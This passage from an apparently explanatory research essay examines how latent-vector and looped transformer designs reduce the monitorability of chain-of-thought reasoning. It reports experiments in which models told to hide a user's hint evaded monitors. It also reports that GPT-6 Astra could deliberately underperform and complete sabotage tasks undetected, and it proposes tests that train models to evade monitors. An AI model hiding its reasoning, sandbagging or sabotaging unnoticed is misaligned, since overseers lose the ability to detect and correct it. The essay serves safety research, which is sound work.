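However, an overseer could record all of these tokens without knowing what any of them meant. Under the rule that Sheffield and colleagues propose for measuring depth, newly invented symbols count as unreadable, just as vectors do.

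### Sending the whole vector forward

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps ordinary words but adds a second channel. At each step, it combines the token it has just chosen with the top-layer vector that an ordinary model would discard:

$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous top-layer vector, $e_t$ is the vector for the chosen token, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are tables of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The token controls the strength of each part of the vector. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token.

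To avoid training one position at a time, Wang, Cai and their co-authors processed the whole text as usual, moved each top-layer vector one position to the right, and processed the whole text again with these vectors included. They did this only in the last quarter of training. They trained models with 1 billion weights, then trained them further to follow instructions. The table compares a full-bandwidth model trained on 200 billion tokens with two ordinary models.

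| Test | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Ordinary, 200 billion tokens | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 64.5% | 67.9% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 43.8% | 45.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.5% | 45.1% | 37.2% | 44.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.4% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 40.3% |

All four scores improved with the feedback turned on, although the weights stayed the same. With feedback, the model nearly matched an ordinary model trained on twice as much text.

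The extra passes use computing power, so training on the same amount of text doesn't mean using the same compute. With those passes included, the full-bandwidth model's main training used as much compute as ordinary training on 256 billion tokens. The later training stages used 18 billion tokens with three passes each, which adds the equivalent of 54 billion, for a total of 310 billion. The larger ordinary model used 418 billion. The full-bandwidth model did almost as well with about three-quarters of the training compute. This is the clearest sign so far that an opaque channel can improve performance for the same compute.

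In November, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a successor, *Attention Latent Feedback*. They found that the top layer isn't the best source of feedback, perhaps because it specialises in choosing the next word. Their design lets every part of the network read the outputs of deeper layers from the previous token. It raised average accuracy across 17 tests from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent on a mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion weights, and beat the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes they tried.

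At 1.6 billion weights, a model with Xiong and colleagues' design matched an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as much text. The design uses two passes in the last quarter of training, which would raise training compute to about 1.25 times. An ordinary model would then need about 10 per cent more compute to match it, a much smaller gain than the 1.38 figure suggests.

The full-bandwidth model also wrote shorter solutions before its instruction training, as expected if it kept some intermediate results in its vectors. The effect was weaker after that training, possibly because the model had learned from solutions written by ordinary models. Its creators warn that the design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, because the model can carry unwritten work from one token to the next.

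### Whether the gains carry over to frontier models

| Design | Model size | Compared with readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | About 124 million weights, later up to 4 billion | Worse at mathematics, and no clear benefit from vectors on logic |
| Looped transformers | Up to 20 billion in published research | Saves memory, with mixed evidence on compute |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion | Nearly equal scores with about a quarter less training compute |
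| Attention latent feedback | Up to 4 billion | Equal performance with about 10 per cent less training compute |

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Wang, Cai and their co-authors expect larger models to benefit more, because they have more layers and therefore richer top-layer vectors. The improvement Xiong and colleagues found stayed about the same between 1.6 and 4 billion weights, but we can't infer much about models hundreds of times larger from such a narrow range.

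OpenAI's use of looping in GPT-6 Astra suggests that the company found it worthwhile. But Astra's high scores don't show how much looping contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same compute.

Frontier companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is awkward to combine with vector feedback. Training often uses answers that a slightly different version of the model wrote, and the program must calculate how likely the current version is to write them. With vector feedback, the program has to go through the answer one token at a time to calculate this exactly. Wang, Cai and their co-authors suggest some approximations but haven't tried them in reinforcement learning.

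### The price of readable reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) discusses the monitorability tax, which is what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable, and tests readability in three ways. The first kind of test changes the prompt and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The second checks whether the monitor can tell how the model solved a task, and the third checks whether it can tell if the output has a particular property, such as a deliberate flaw. The score depends on both detecting these things and avoiding false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

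They found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, get about the same capability, and learn more from the reasoning. The smaller model needed more compute overall, and this extra compute is the tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 100 billion weights writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 25 billion weights writes 6,000. If compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the smaller model uses 50 per cent more.

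The small-model experiments give a first estimate of how much extra training compute a developer would need to avoid an opaque architecture. Doing without the full-bandwidth design would take about a third more, and doing without Xiong and colleagues' version would take about 10 per cent more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Sheffield and colleagues assume, these amounts correspond to about ten weeks and three weeks of growth. The extra compute could be much larger or smaller at frontier scale, and an opaque model that also wrote much less would save money with each use.

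### Adding loops to the same model

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured how looping affects the readability of a model's reasoning. They used Ouro because they could change its number of loops without changing its weights. They gave the model a question and a user's correct guess at the answer, and sometimes told it to hide its use of the guess. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning revealed that the guess had led to the answer.

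A model may also find the right answer by itself, so the researchers first estimated how often the guess made the difference. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the guess and $p_0$ the rate without it, at least

$R = \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$

of the successes with the guess are due to it. The monitorability score is the share of those successes that the monitor flags, divided by $R$, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the guess raises the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, $R$ is 0.5. If the monitor flags 30 per cent of the successes, the score is 0.6.

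When the smaller Ouro model was told to hide the guess, running it for eight loops instead of four made it harder to monitor on three of eight tasks.

| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

The scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The model didn't write less with eight loops, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the decline. In one logic example, a model with four loops openly worked towards the user's guess. With six loops it treated the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

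The hidden computation added by the extra loops reduced readability but hardly improved performance. The smaller model's average success rate under this instruction was 66.7 per cent with four loops and 67.2 per cent with eight. But four loops is Ouro's normal setting, and a model designed for eight might have gained more from them.

The researchers also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to hide the guess, Nanbeige had an average score of 78.8 per cent, while the ordinary models scored between 66.2 and 79.3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the Ouro test, because Nanbeige runs its layers only twice and the models differ in their training data and much else. Still, it suggests a small amount of looping doesn't necessarily make a model hard to monitor.

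### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the most important case because people use it for serious work. Its system card, the safety report OpenAI published with it, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. The decline therefore can't be due only to Astra writing less.

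OpenAI says Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the number of such tasks grows as models become able to do more without writing.

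OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This may mean that Astra behaves better. But a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning will also raise fewer flags if the model writes less about what it is doing, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour.

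OpenAI has not publicly established why Astra is less monitorable. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang discuss greater capability and the looped design as possible explanations. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's makes a very deep network unlikely. Greenblatt called the statement "consistent with" the adjustable dial he was worried about, but he did not claim that greater depth had caused the decline in monitorability.

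Redwood Research suggests checking whether a new design raises a model's ability without written reasoning by more than its overall improvement and past trends would predict. Suppose earlier models gained 5 points without written reasoning for every 10 they gained overall. If a looped model gained 12 points without written reasoning and 10 overall, greater general capability would not fully explain its improvement in hidden reasoning.

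Companies may be changing how they train models as well as the architecture. In November 2026, Redwood Research noticed that Google DeepMind's safety report for its Gemini 4 models seems to mention in passing that the company trains on the chain of thought. Redwood could not tell whether this was intentional. Such training could make reasoning less informative even with an ordinary architecture.

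### An experiment that could separate capability from opacity

The most useful test would compare two models that have the same training data, compute and scores, but only one of which has to reason in readable text. The scores need to match because a more capable model may write less, whatever its architecture.

The full-bandwidth transformer is a convenient starting point because researchers can already turn off its feedback without changing its weights, although its scores then fall by a few points. They could let the version without feedback write longer solutions until its scores matched those of the version with feedback, and record how much extra compute this took. A fairer test would also train a separate ordinary model, since the full-bandwidth model learned to work with feedback.

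They would then measure how readable each model's reasoning is. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use an AI model to score legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A model that kept half its calculation in vectors might write legible text with poor coverage.

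These scores describe how a model reasons when nobody encourages it to hide anything. Redwood therefore suggests also giving models a secret harmful task alongside their ordinary one, and checking how often they complete it without being caught. Researchers could start by simply telling the models to avoid detection, then improve that instruction, and finally train the models to evade the monitor.

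| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same compute and scores, but one model is much more readable | Developers can avoid the opacity at no cost in capability, at this size |
| The readable model needs more compute to match the scores | The extra compute is the monitorability tax |
| The readable model can't match the scores at any reasonable cost | Some capability depends on the opaque channel |
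| Both models are equally readable | This architecture isn't what makes reasoning hard to monitor |

As with the bottleneck test on DiffusionGemma, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning. They would also have to test several model sizes to see whether the tax grows. A university could probably afford the test on a model with 1 billion weights. Only a few companies could run it at frontier scale, and each would have to train a second expensive model that it might never sell.
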